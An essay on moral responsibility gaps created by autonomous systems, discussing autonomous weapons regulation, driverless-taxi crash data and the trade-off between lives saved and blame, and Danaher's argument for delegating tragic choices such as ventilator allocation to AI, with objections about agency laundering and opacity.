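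A system that lowers average risk can also be unfair. Suppose that driverless taxis halve the risk to pedestrians overall but triple it for people in wheelchairs, whom their cameras often fail to recognise. This would be policy F on a smaller scale. Simpson and Müller state their condition for civilians as a single group, but Lenman's principle requires a justification that each person could accept. The condition should therefore apply separately to any group that testers have reason to think is at greater risk.

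### Who sets the tolerance level

People who never agreed to a risk cannot bargain over its size, so Simpson and Müller think governments have a duty to decide how reliable these weapons must be. Governments must also license them only after thorough testing and inspection. Engineers must build weapons to that standard, and commanders must use them only in the conditions the standard was set for. If a government fails to regulate and has no excuse, it is to blame for the deaths that a proper standard would have prevented.

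Simpson and Müller set out a scheme for regulating autonomous weapons in an earlier policy memo, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Killer Robots* (2014). An international agency would set technical standards, national bodies would issue licences, and a manufacturer that distributed a substandard weapon would be guilty of a war crime. Armies could let a weapon kill without a human operator only for a compelling military reason, such as unreliable communications or a swarm too large for people to control. They thought outside enforcement was necessary because a weapon that kills too many foreign civilians can still destroy its targets and protect the soldiers of the country that uses it.

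A taxi company has a similar conflict of interest, since many of the people its cars might hit are not its customers. Simpson and Müller say that people's willingness to pay for a system shows that they consider it valuable overall. Willingness to pay is some evidence of this when the buyers also bear the risk, but a passenger's fare is no evidence of whether pedestrians would accept the risk.

An industry that sets itself a lax standard is not excused by meeting it, because the tolerance level is what morality requires, not what the industry has published. The case is harder when a lax standard has the force of law. Simpson and Müller think that an engineer who follows such a standard, and is permissibly ignorant that it is too lax, may be exempt from responsibility, which then falls on the public. But a company that lobbied for the standard, or gave the regulator misleading test results,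 cannot plead ignorance. A regulator without independent access to the evidence may be unable to tell an honest company from a dishonest one. Blaming the public is also unsatisfactory, since most of its members had no say in the standard, and it could leave the problem of many hands unsolved.

### When no one knows the failure rate

Comparing a machine with the people it replaces requires an estimate of how often the machine fails. Drug companies can make such estimates with trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them hallucinates, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, as long as those patients are like the people who will take it later. Armies can't test a machine this way because they can't stage thousands of battles that are like the next one.

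Even a rifle's reliability depends on where it is used. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that a rifle may be very reliable in a laboratory, jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, and do worse still in a sandy desert. An autonomous weapon's reliability also depends on the enemy, who will look for camouflage and tactics that defeat the weapon.

One solution is to restrict where a weapon operates. Simpson and Müller suggest air-to-air combat, space, the sea below the surface and nearly uninhabited land. Müller gives the example of Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships against missiles and other threats. Its commander lets it fire on its own only when fast-moving, missile-like objects are almost certainly hostile. In places with hardly any civilians, an army can be confident that the risk to them is low without knowing exactly how often the weapon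 makes mistakes.

An army that cannot estimate the risk from a machine has no basis for claiming that it is lower than the risk from human soldiers. Rao concedes that sufficiently rigorous tests may not yet be possible and suggests that armies might have to delay deployment, though he opposes a complete ban. The risk is harder to estimate if the machine keeps learning, because old test results may no longer describe how it behaves. Testers could not even list the situations in which they would need to test a general agent.

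Unknown faults also produce blameless failures, which differ from the bridge collapse. The engineers could have built a stronger bridge, but they had good reason to accept the risk of an extreme flood. No one at the taxi company decided that detecting a woman with a mirror would cost too much, because no one knew about the fault. Simpson and Müller allow for excuses, but their argument justifies only the failures that a proper tolerance level permits. It does not justify a collision caused by an unknown fault that made the cars too dangerous.

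If that sort of risk is acceptable, it must be because the company tested the cars enough before putting them on the road, even though no amount of testing finds every fault. The company and its regulator have to be able to defend their judgement that the testing was enough, and they have to revise it after the accident because they now know about mirrors. If the company keeps running the same cars without checking them, it will be to blame for the next collision.

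## Weighing a gap against lives saved

Even a taxi company that has tested its cars properly will injure some people who have no one to blame. One defence of letting it operate concedes that this is a loss and holds that the lives saved are worth more:

1. The system causes less harm than the people it replaces.
2. It leaves some harms for which no one is to blame.
3. Preventing harm matters more than having someone to blame for it.
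4. So the gap is acceptable.

The argument needs more than these premises. It also matters how much harm is prevented and how large the gap is, since someone can agree that preventing harm is more important and still deny that sparing one person a bruise would justify leaving a hundred bereaved families with no one to hold responsible. The premises also cover only two options, relying on people or using a system with a gap. If an equally safe system could operate with a smaller gap, the conclusion would not follow.

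### An invented fleet

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and that 70 of these deaths are the fault of a driver who was drunk, speeding or not paying attention. A driverless fleet replaces all the drivers and kills 40 people a year. Investigators trace five of those deaths to the company's negligence and find no one to blame for the other 35.

| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
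|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Someone is to blame | 70 | 5 | −65 |
| No one is to blame | 30 | 35 | +5 |

The number of deaths without a culprit rises only from 30 to 35, though their share rises from 30 to almost 88 per cent because total deaths fall from 100 to 40. Let *w* be how much worse a death is when no one is to blame for it, measured in deaths. The total harm is then 100 + 30*w* with human drivers and 40 + 35*w* with the fleet. The fleet is worse only if *w* is more than 12, so a critic would have to think that lacking a culprit is more than twelve times as bad as the death itself.

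The critic might reply that the 30 blameless deaths under human drivers are pure accidents and should not count as gaps. If all 35 of the fleet's blameless deaths do count, the fleet is worse when 35*w* exceeds 60, which means *w* is more than about 1.7. So even on this count, the fleet is worse only if having no one to blame for a death matters more than the death itself.

Now suppose the fleet also kills 100 people, in the same ways as the human drivers did, and the company is again to blame for five of the deaths. The lives-saved argument gives no reason to prefer this fleet, so the choice depends entirely on *w*. Anyone who thinks having a culprit has some value should keep the human drivers. Mainz and colleagues would see a pro tanto reason for the fleet, because fewer people would be responsible for wrongdoing.

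A small safety gain may not be enough either. If having no one to blame for a death counts as a tenth of an additional death, and the company is still to blame for five of the fleet's deaths, the fleet is the better choice only if it kills no more than 94 people. Having someone to blame can therefore decide a close case, but it matters little if the fleet is much safer.

Sparrow would reject this trade-off for weapons because he thinks fighting is permissible only if someone can be held responsible. Requiring the same of cars is harder to defend. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, published by the Governors Highway Safety Association, its head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill. His complaint is fair against anyone who would keep the more dangerous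 drivers merely because their victims can blame someone, but it isn't evidence of how much safer the cars are.

### What the crash data support

Nearly all the evidence on the first premise concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, because other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures upwards because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

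In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers from 2021 to 2024, again excluding freeways. Operators had to report even slight contacts to the federal regulator, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for the Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

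| Type of crash | Analysis | Driverless miles | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable to the police | Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% | 60–75% |
| Non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 81% | 68–89% |
| Any injury | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% | about 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 271.3 million | 95% | about 85–99% |

The last two intervals are approximate calculations from Waymo's totals, which imply about 183 injury crashes where the human benchmark predicts 1,024, and three serious crashes where it predicts 58. The calculations treat the benchmark as exact, so the intervals account for chance but not for errors in the comparison.

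The two analyses agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage data. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on very few crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

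Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the common criticism that it is unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answered this criticism with a study of insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this study Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general over 25.3 million miles, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

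Drivers of new cars can also be drunk or distracted, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating an average that includes such drivers does not show that a car is safe. But the first premise concerns the people whom the system replaces. A driverless taxi prevents more harm than the average suggests if it replaces a drunk driver, and less if it replaces a sober professional. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxis and ride-hailing services.

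Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people on board. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes involving several operators' cars and estimated that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. An empty car does benefit the person who would otherwise have been driving it, but Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population.

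The mileage is too low to support a claim about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes by driverless Waymos, compared with 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes for human drivers. If a fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, we would expect about 1.1 such involvements over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. Over 271.3 million miles, we would expect about six. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which amounts to between three and four expected deaths over the same 271.3 million miles.

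The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos since the IIHS study period, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and says that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. With so few deaths, one more or one fewer would change the rate a lot, and Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference.

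The company has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation covered only crashes that human drivers had got into, so it could not reveal deaths that only a machine would cause. The fall in serious injuries makes some fall in deaths likely, but no one yet knows whether it is as large as the fall from 100 to 40 in the invented example.

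Waymo's results also don't show that other companies' cars are safe. In 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise ended its driverless service the same year. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the federal regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

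### How many of the harms lack a culprit

The second premise is true of fewer crashes than one might expect. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and possibly to another five, so many of the people hurt in such crashes may have a human driver to blame. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off in Austin. Investigators can ask who made and maintained the wheel, as they would with any other car.

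These judgements depend on crash descriptions that the operators write themselves and may slant. Jang used a language model to decide from such descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. Separate data on the points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's output matched in only seven of them. People may read more critically than the model did, but the operators' wording could mislead them too.

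Some failures also have a known history. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software update because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is investigating whether the update worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* describes a case in Austin in which a car stopped for the bus and requested help from a remote worker, then drove on after the worker gave it incorrect information.

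If a car hit a child in this way, the company could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Whether anyone was to blame would depend on how well the company had tested the update and trained the worker. Saving lives overall would not excuse a fault the company knew about and could have repaired.

### The people saved and the people harmed

Suppose that 25 of the 40 people killed by the invented fleet would have died under human drivers anyway. The fleet then saves 75 people and kills 15 who would have lived. The benefit to the 75 does not compensate the 15, most of whose families will also have no one to blame. This objection applies to the third premise, because the total does not show who gains and who loses.

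The usual reply is that no one knows beforehand who will be among the 15, so if the fleet lowers everyone's risk, each person has a reason to accept it. Simpson and Müller took this kind of justification from Lenman. The reply fails for any group whose risk the fleet raises.

Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists, so the gains extend beyond its passengers. Teoh and colleagues had only three cyclist crashes, and their result was compatible with anything from a 62 per cent reduction to nearly four times the human rate. The newer figures are therefore an advance, although they do not separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians.

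Road workers on freeways may be one group that faces more risk. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Safer driving on city streets does little for a freeway worker if the same cars are more likely than human drivers to enter a closed lane.

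### New kinds of accident

Waymo's safety figures are consistent with the freeway ban because they exclude freeways and, according to the company, no one was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zones. Crash records also omit harms that don't involve a crash. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, and the crew had to take another route, according to Centrum.cz. If a patient had died because of the delay, the death might not have been included in a comparison of crash rates. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Infobae that companies can use summary figures as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

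When driverless cars crash, the mix of crashes seems mostly favourable. Jang found that collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers'. Single-vehicle crashes were also much less common. In serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about one-eighth as often as they were hit, whereas human drivers do both equally often. The IIHS study's lead author, Eric Teoh, says in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that Waymos get into "less egregious types of crashes".

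Jang cites a 2024 comparison by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that automated cars had a lower accident risk than human-driven cars in most situations but more than five times the risk at dawn and dusk. Their data included cars with driver-assistance systems, so the result may not apply to driverless taxis.

Unfamiliar failures make the total number of deaths harder to predict, although a new kind of death is no worse than an old one and the argument already accounts for it if the total includes it. Human drivers make different mistakes, so a city's record is a fairly good guide to its next year. Cars that run the same software can share a fault, and one update can add or remove it everywhere. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because they failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual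 traffic control* reports that the company issued two more recalls in November, one involving closed freeway lanes and the other involving police directing traffic at junctions. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways across the country.

These failures are also the most likely to leave a responsibility gap, because a human driver who went past traffic cones into a group of workers would normally be responsible. A fleet could cause fewer deaths every year while more of those deaths left a gap.

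### Whether the trade-off is real

The comparison so far has been between the fleet and human drivers, but a city could also run the same cars and assign more responsibility for them. In the invented example, the law might require the company to put a named officer in charge of looking for faults, to explain each death to the family and to pay compensation. If these duties cause no additional deaths, the fleet still saves 60 people, so the lives saved are no reason to omit the duties.

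Some states already assign responsibility for traffic offences in this way, without requiring cars to be less safe. San Francisco's police could not use their ordinary ticketing procedure when a car had no driver. Centrum.cz reports that since July 2026, officers in California have been able to write a notice of the violation instead, which the manufacturer must send to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone was at risk of injury. The DMV can respond by restricting the cars or suspending the company's permit, though the notice itself is neither a fine nor a finding of guilt. Texas holds the vehicle's owner or the permit holder responsible for traffic offences while the automated system is driving.

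The objection is strongest against gaps in obligation and compensation, because a legislature can decide who has to prevent harm and who has to pay for it. It can't close a gap in answerability as easily, because an officer can't explain a decision that no engineer understands. A regulator could require software that engineers find easier to interpret, but if that software drove less well, there would be a real trade-off between explaining decisions and saving lives.

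A law cannot make a careful company blameworthy, so some culpability gap would remain. But the gap might shrink, because once someone has a duty to look for a certain kind of fault, failing to look becomes negligence. Looking properly may also prevent the death.

Assigning responsibility could also lead to more deaths if it delayed the cars. If the invented city waited a year for its legislature to agree on the rules, 60 more people would die. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But that modelling is about waiting for better cars, not for rules about responsibility. Legislators can often write those rules while companies are still testing, and they can apply some of them to cars already in service. California's regulator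 kept Waymo off the freeways without stopping its service on city streets. A company that says a particular duty would lead to more deaths should be able to estimate how many and explain why the duty could not be phased in.

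## Relief from tragic choices

The argument from lives saved treats a responsibility gap as a loss that other benefits can outweigh. Danaher thinks a gap can itself be a benefit, because it can free people from choices that nobody can make without failing someone. His argument has three steps:

1. Some moral choices are *tragic*. They involve a conflict that no decision can resolve, and whatever a person chooses leaves a *moral remainder*, a claim that she has not met.
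2. People cope by denying that the choice is tragic, by delegating it or by taking responsibility for it, and each of these has a cost.
3. Machines make delegation less costly because they do not suffer under the burden, but people gain from this only if they don't then look for someone to answer for the result.

The taxi hit the woman with the mirror because it failed to detect her. Stopping would have wronged no one, so the case involved no tragic choice. Even if Danaher is right, then, his argument covers few of the accidents philosophers have in mind when they discuss responsibility gaps. It applies better to allocating ventilators or hospital funds, where someone with a good claim has to go without.

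### Moral remainders

Danaher takes his account of tragic choices from Bernard Williams and from Lisa Tessman, a philosopher who writes about moral failure. Tessman distinguishes ordinary moral conflicts, in which one obligation may override and cancel the other, from dilemmas, in which neither does. In an example adapted from Danaher, a doctor has one ventilator and two patients, aged 80 and 50, who will die without it.

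Some philosophers deny that this is a dilemma because no one can have an obligation to do the impossible. The doctor cannot save both patients, so she has no obligation to save both. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's case against responsibility gaps relies on the same principle. Other philosophers say that one obligation outweighs the other. They might compare the quality-adjusted years of life each patient stands to gain and conclude that the doctor ought to save the one who would gain more.

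Williams thought that such arguments misunderstand moral conflicts, which he held resemble conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. If a man believes he married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday, he gives up his first belief entirely. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and he goes to Aruba, he may still wish he had gone to New York. Similarly, the doctor who saves one patient still feels that she failed the other. Tessman adds two reasons to think this feeling is accurate. Values such as freedom and equality do not reduce to a single scale, and each person is unique, so saving one patient does not meet the doctor's obligation to the other.

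Danaher admits that both reasons are controversial, but says his argument may need only that choices *seem* tragic, or that people are unsure, because they will feel guilty anyway. This makes his case weaker than it looks. If the remainder is only apparent, the doctor's guilt is a mistake, and a colleague could help her by explaining why. If it is real, delegating the choice to a machine does not remove it and can relieve only the person who would otherwise have decided. The patient who dies had the same claim on the hospital whether a doctor or a computer turned him away.

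### Three ways of coping

Danaher calls the first way of coping *illusionism*. The doctor tells herself that the choice was clear from the numbers and that she owed the older patient nothing. This lets her keep working, whereas dwelling on every loss might leave her unable to decide anything. But she has to avoid the truth, and she may lose the comfort this gives her when she meets the patient's family.

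She could instead accept that the choice is hers and live with it, which Danaher calls *responsibilisation*. Most people admire this, and it exercises her moral judgement. But it can also cause her years of distress, and the family may blame her for choosing wrongly when there was no right choice.

The third way is *delegation*. Danaher relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that legal authorities serve people by reasoning on their behalf. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can ask an arbitrator, but she is useful to them only if she decides what is fair. A hospital could similarly give the choice to a triage committee, but the committee's members would then bear the burden of making it. Danaher compares them to the people Facebook employs to review violent and abusive posts, who suffer from seeing the posts so that others don't have to. People who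 always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

The hospital could let software allocate its ventilators. Current machines feel no distress, so no committee would have to suffer in the doctor's place. But if the hospital later makes the doctor answer for the software's decision, she bears the burden again. Danaher therefore thinks that no one should regard the choice as theirs to make, and that it would then be illegitimate to blame someone for it afterwards.

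This is a kind of obligation gap, and a culpability gap follows from it. The obligation gap cannot be complete, because someone must have the job of checking that the system is reliable and takes account of the competing claims. Danaher would delegate only when people are confident of both. He also wants people to deliberate openly beforehand about whether the choice really is tragic and whether relief is worth the loss of human agency. He would leave people enough hard decisions to keep their judgement in practice.

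In a 2022 Jotwell review of Danaher's paper, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof extended the example of content moderators to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage, though she still expects to argue for closing most responsibility gaps. These examples support automation better than gaps. The moderators suffer largely because of what they have to watch, and software would spare them that even if a manager remained fully responsible for every decision about what to remove.

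### Whether handing over a choice brings relief

The best evidence that people feel better when someone else makes a tragic choice comes from *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009), which analysed 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. In the nine American cases the parents had made the decision, and in the ten French cases the doctors had. The American parents often spoke of guilt, and one mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents expressed guilt. But the American parents also dealt with medical teams that changed more often, and the French doctors seem to have told parents less about the alternatives, so the interviews cannot show that making the decision caused the guilt.

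Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with students at Cornell University. In the first, 177 students imagined that they were the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. If the doctors withdrew treatment, she would die. If they continued, she had a 40 per cent chance of dying and a 60 per cent chance of surviving with severe disabilities. One group of students made the choice themselves. A second group read that the doctors had explained both options and decided to withdraw treatment. A third group read about the doctors' decision without learning that treatment could have continued. The main comparison left out students who chose to continue treatment, so Julie died in every case compared.

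All three experiments measured negative emotions on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Experiment | Student chose | Doctors chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doctors explained both options | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| 1. Doctors did not mention continuing | 7.35 | 7.53 |
| 2. Doctors decided to continue treatment | 6.97 | 6.25 |
| 3. Doctors gave no opinion on the best option | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| 3. Doctors said only withdrawal made sense | 6.81 | 6.89 |

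Students felt less bad when the doctors chose, except in the second and last rows, where the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The relief did not depend on agreeing with the doctors. In the second experiment, with 146 students, the doctors picked the less popular option, and even students who would have chosen differently felt better than those who had to choose themselves.

The third experiment, with 145 students, is harder to interpret. Botti and colleagues conclude that choosers feel less responsible when a doctor tells them there is only one sensible option. Choosers did feel 0.61 points better when the doctors gave a firm opinion, but students who had no choice felt 0.49 points worse, which accounts for nearly half of the change in the difference between the two groups.

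The students were also ambivalent. Choosers in the first experiment strongly disliked having to decide, but they did not want to give up the choice. On average, they rated how much they liked having to decide at 1.60 out of 9, and how much they would rather the doctors had decided at 2.74.

These results support Danaher's claim that delegation can bring relief, but they do not show that the relief requires a responsibility gap. The doctors in the story remained responsible for withdrawing treatment, and the students felt better anyway. Danaher would reply that real doctors then bear the burden, which is a fair point but needs separate evidence about doctors. The students also did not decide to delegate, because the experimenters took the choice away from them. Someone who hands a choice over may feel responsible for doing so.

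Relief may not last either. The French study *Context of a neonatal death affects parental perception of end-of-life care* followed parents whose doctors had asked them only to approve a decision the team had already made. Three months later, some remembered being the main decision-makers. Parents who said while their baby was in hospital that they had agreed to or taken part in the decision were more anxious five months after the death, but the study found no such link for parents who said so at three months.

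Research on AI has not yet tested the case that matters most to Danaher, in which someone hands a tragic choice to a machine. Advice alone may bring little relief. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral decisions after reading an AI model's reasoning. Those interviewed used the reasoning as a guide but still felt the decision was theirs. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students let an AI agent do everyday tasks and generally thought it had succeeded, yet some regretted that it had acted without their permission. Their regret was strongest over email, the task with the lowest success ratings, so poor performance may partly explain it.

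A machine can also leave a person in charge with little to decide. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that restricting the choices of someone who oversees an AI system can make decisions safer and more accurate but may undermine her moral responsibility. It warns that designers may be tempted to offer her "pseudo-choices". A doctor who had to press a button to confirm the software's only acceptable option would get the blame for a decision she had not really made, which is the opposite of what Danaher wants.

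Even real relief might make decisions worse. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) points out that conscience makes people think longer about decisions with moral weight, and says passing such decisions to a machine without a conscience "seems like cheating". Hospital managers who hate turning patients away have a strong motive to buy more ventilators before the next epidemic. That motive would be weaker if software turned the patients away and no manager felt responsible.

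### Drawing lots

One objection to Danaher is that people could escape a tragic choice by drawing lots, without AI. If three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two, a lottery is quick and does not rank the value of their lives. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often a good idea and notes that computers can run large ones. But he thinks lotteries are unsuitable when the claims are unequal or when there are too many considerations for a person to weigh. A hospital, for example, would not want to divide its budget among dozens of treatments at random.

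His reply is right about budgets, but it no longer applies to the clearest tragic choices. When two patients have equally strong claims, a lottery spares the doctor the choice just as software would, and she can tell the family exactly why their father did not get the ventilator. AI has an advantage only when some allocations are better than others, and then those who lose out have more reason to ask for an explanation, because the decision may have been a bad one.

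### Responsibility for delegating

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people cannot delegate their responsibility to a machine. In Danaher's version of his example, hospital managers have to divide money among treatments for different illnesses. They let a machine do it, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that. Porter, in a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, similarly traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate, even though they later lack control and knowledge.

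Danaher replies that delegating a choice is a different act from making it, and that someone can be blameless for delegating a choice they could have been blamed for making. The farmers are not responsible for how the arbitrator divides their field, but the arbitrator is, and either farmer can ask her reasons. When the hospital uses a machine, no one has the arbitrator's role. The farmers also agreed to arbitration, whereas patients may not know that software is deciding whether they get a ventilator.

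Someone also has to set the software's goal. Suppose the 80-year-old has a 60 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator and would then live another eight years, while the 50-year-old has a 40 per cent chance and would live another 30. Software set to save as many patients as possible will choose the 80-year-old. If it is set to save as many years of life as possible, it will choose the 50-year-old, whose expected gain is 0.4 × 30 = 12 years, compared with 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 years for the 80-year-old. Whoever sets the goal makes the tragic choice in advance, for patients she doesn't know. She remains responsible for that choice, though making it this way may be much less painful than making it at the bedside.

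Danaher's boldest reply is that often no one should bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice, even when a person makes it, because it is unfair to blame someone for a conflict that nobody could resolve. If so, nothing is lost when a machine makes the choice instead. But on Himmelreich's definition, a machine leaves a responsibility gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible, so if a doctor would not have been, there is no gap to welcome. Danaher would then have shown only that people should stop blaming doctors for tragic choices, which they could do without handing those choices to machines.

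He could avoid this by saying that the doctor, though not to blame, would still have had to explain her decision. The machine would then leave a real gap in answerability. But this gap would be hard to present as a benefit to the family, who may accept that nobody did wrong and still want to know why their father was the one who went without.

### Cover for agency laundering

The managers might also delegate in order to avoid awkward questions. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, define *agency laundering* by five conditions:

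1. A person is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She ensures that something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, helps to cause what happens.
3. She suggests that it has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures how far she caused the outcome herself.
5. As a result, she fails to give an adequate account of something for which she is responsible.

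In an example from Rubel and colleagues, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee that she knows will vote to abolish it, and then tells the subject's angry supporters that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues contrast her with a head who also expects the committee to abolish the subject but appoints it because she believes in democratic government. The second head owes her colleagues only an explanation of why she set up the committee, and she can give an honest one.

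They also discuss Houston's schools, which used a statistical system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended it as a reliable measure of students' progress. But the American Statistical Association had said in 2014 that most studies had found teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores such systems use. Teachers dismissed as ineffective therefore got a misleading explanation.

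Danaher replies that laundering is no problem when the choice is tragic, because people should not have to take responsibility for it. But Rubel and colleagues object to the concealment, which this reply does not address. The department head wrongs her colleagues by hiding her reasons, even if abolishing the subject was justified. A hospital that misled a family about a tragic choice would wrong them in the same way.

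Danaher's better reply is that institutions should decide openly whether to delegate. Rubel and colleagues largely agree. They say talk of a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency, for instance if a toymaker blames an injury on the opacity of machine learning. But they accept that an institution could knowingly create a gap for good reasons and remain answerable for doing so. Danaher also suggests that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm.

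Openness would have to include how the choice became tragic. A hospital might truthfully say that it had two patients and one ventilator, but leave out that it had cancelled an order for ten more to save money. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to machines than when they delegated to other people. Delegation may also make it easier to do wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes an experiment with about 800 people in which one group could either report ten die rolls themselves or have a machine do it, telling it only whether to aim for accuracy or profit. Neither experiment concerned tragic choices, but both give a reason for someone outside the hospital to check whether a choice was really tragic.

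The strictest safeguards would also remove the relief. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also have independent reasons for the sentence. Rubel and colleagues think this prevents laundering, and it does so by leaving the judge with the whole decision. To relieve the doctor, the hospital would need something more like the second department head's committee, with its managers answering for their decision to use the software.

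### Hiding the trade-off

Danaher's last objection is that algorithms can make tragic choices harder to ignore. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The debate that followed showed that a risk score usually cannot be fair in every way that people want. Some invented numbers show why:

| | Group A | Group B |
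|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high risk but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, a high-risk rating is correct 80 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of those who will reoffend receive one. But among people who will not reoffend, 10 out of 50 in group A (20 per cent) are also rated high-risk, compared with 4 out of 80 in group B (5 per cent). Unless the score becomes perfectly accurate, officials can equalise these error rates only by letting at least one of the two 80 per cent figures differ between the groups. Judges who rely on their own impressions may never notice that they are making this choice. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues consider it an advantage of algorithms that officials who use them have to face the choice.

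Danaher concedes that systems can work this way but says designers could also build opaque ones. A hospital could train software on thousands of past decisions without anyone knowing how much weight it gave to a patient's age. He thinks opacity might sometimes be preferable because it makes delegation less burdensome. He calls the result a "meta-tragedy", since choosing between relief and responsibility is itself a kind of tragic choice.

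This reply seriously weakens Danaher's argument. He had said that people should delegate only when they are confident that a system takes account of the moral trade-offs, and opacity makes that confidence hard to justify. The hospital could still check how many patients of each age got a ventilator and how many survived. But if the software turned away more disabled patients, the managers might be unable to tell whether it was basing its decisions on those patients' chances of survival or repeating earlier doctors' prejudice. The managers would also be close to illusionism, which Danaher considers the least attractive way of coping with tragic choices.

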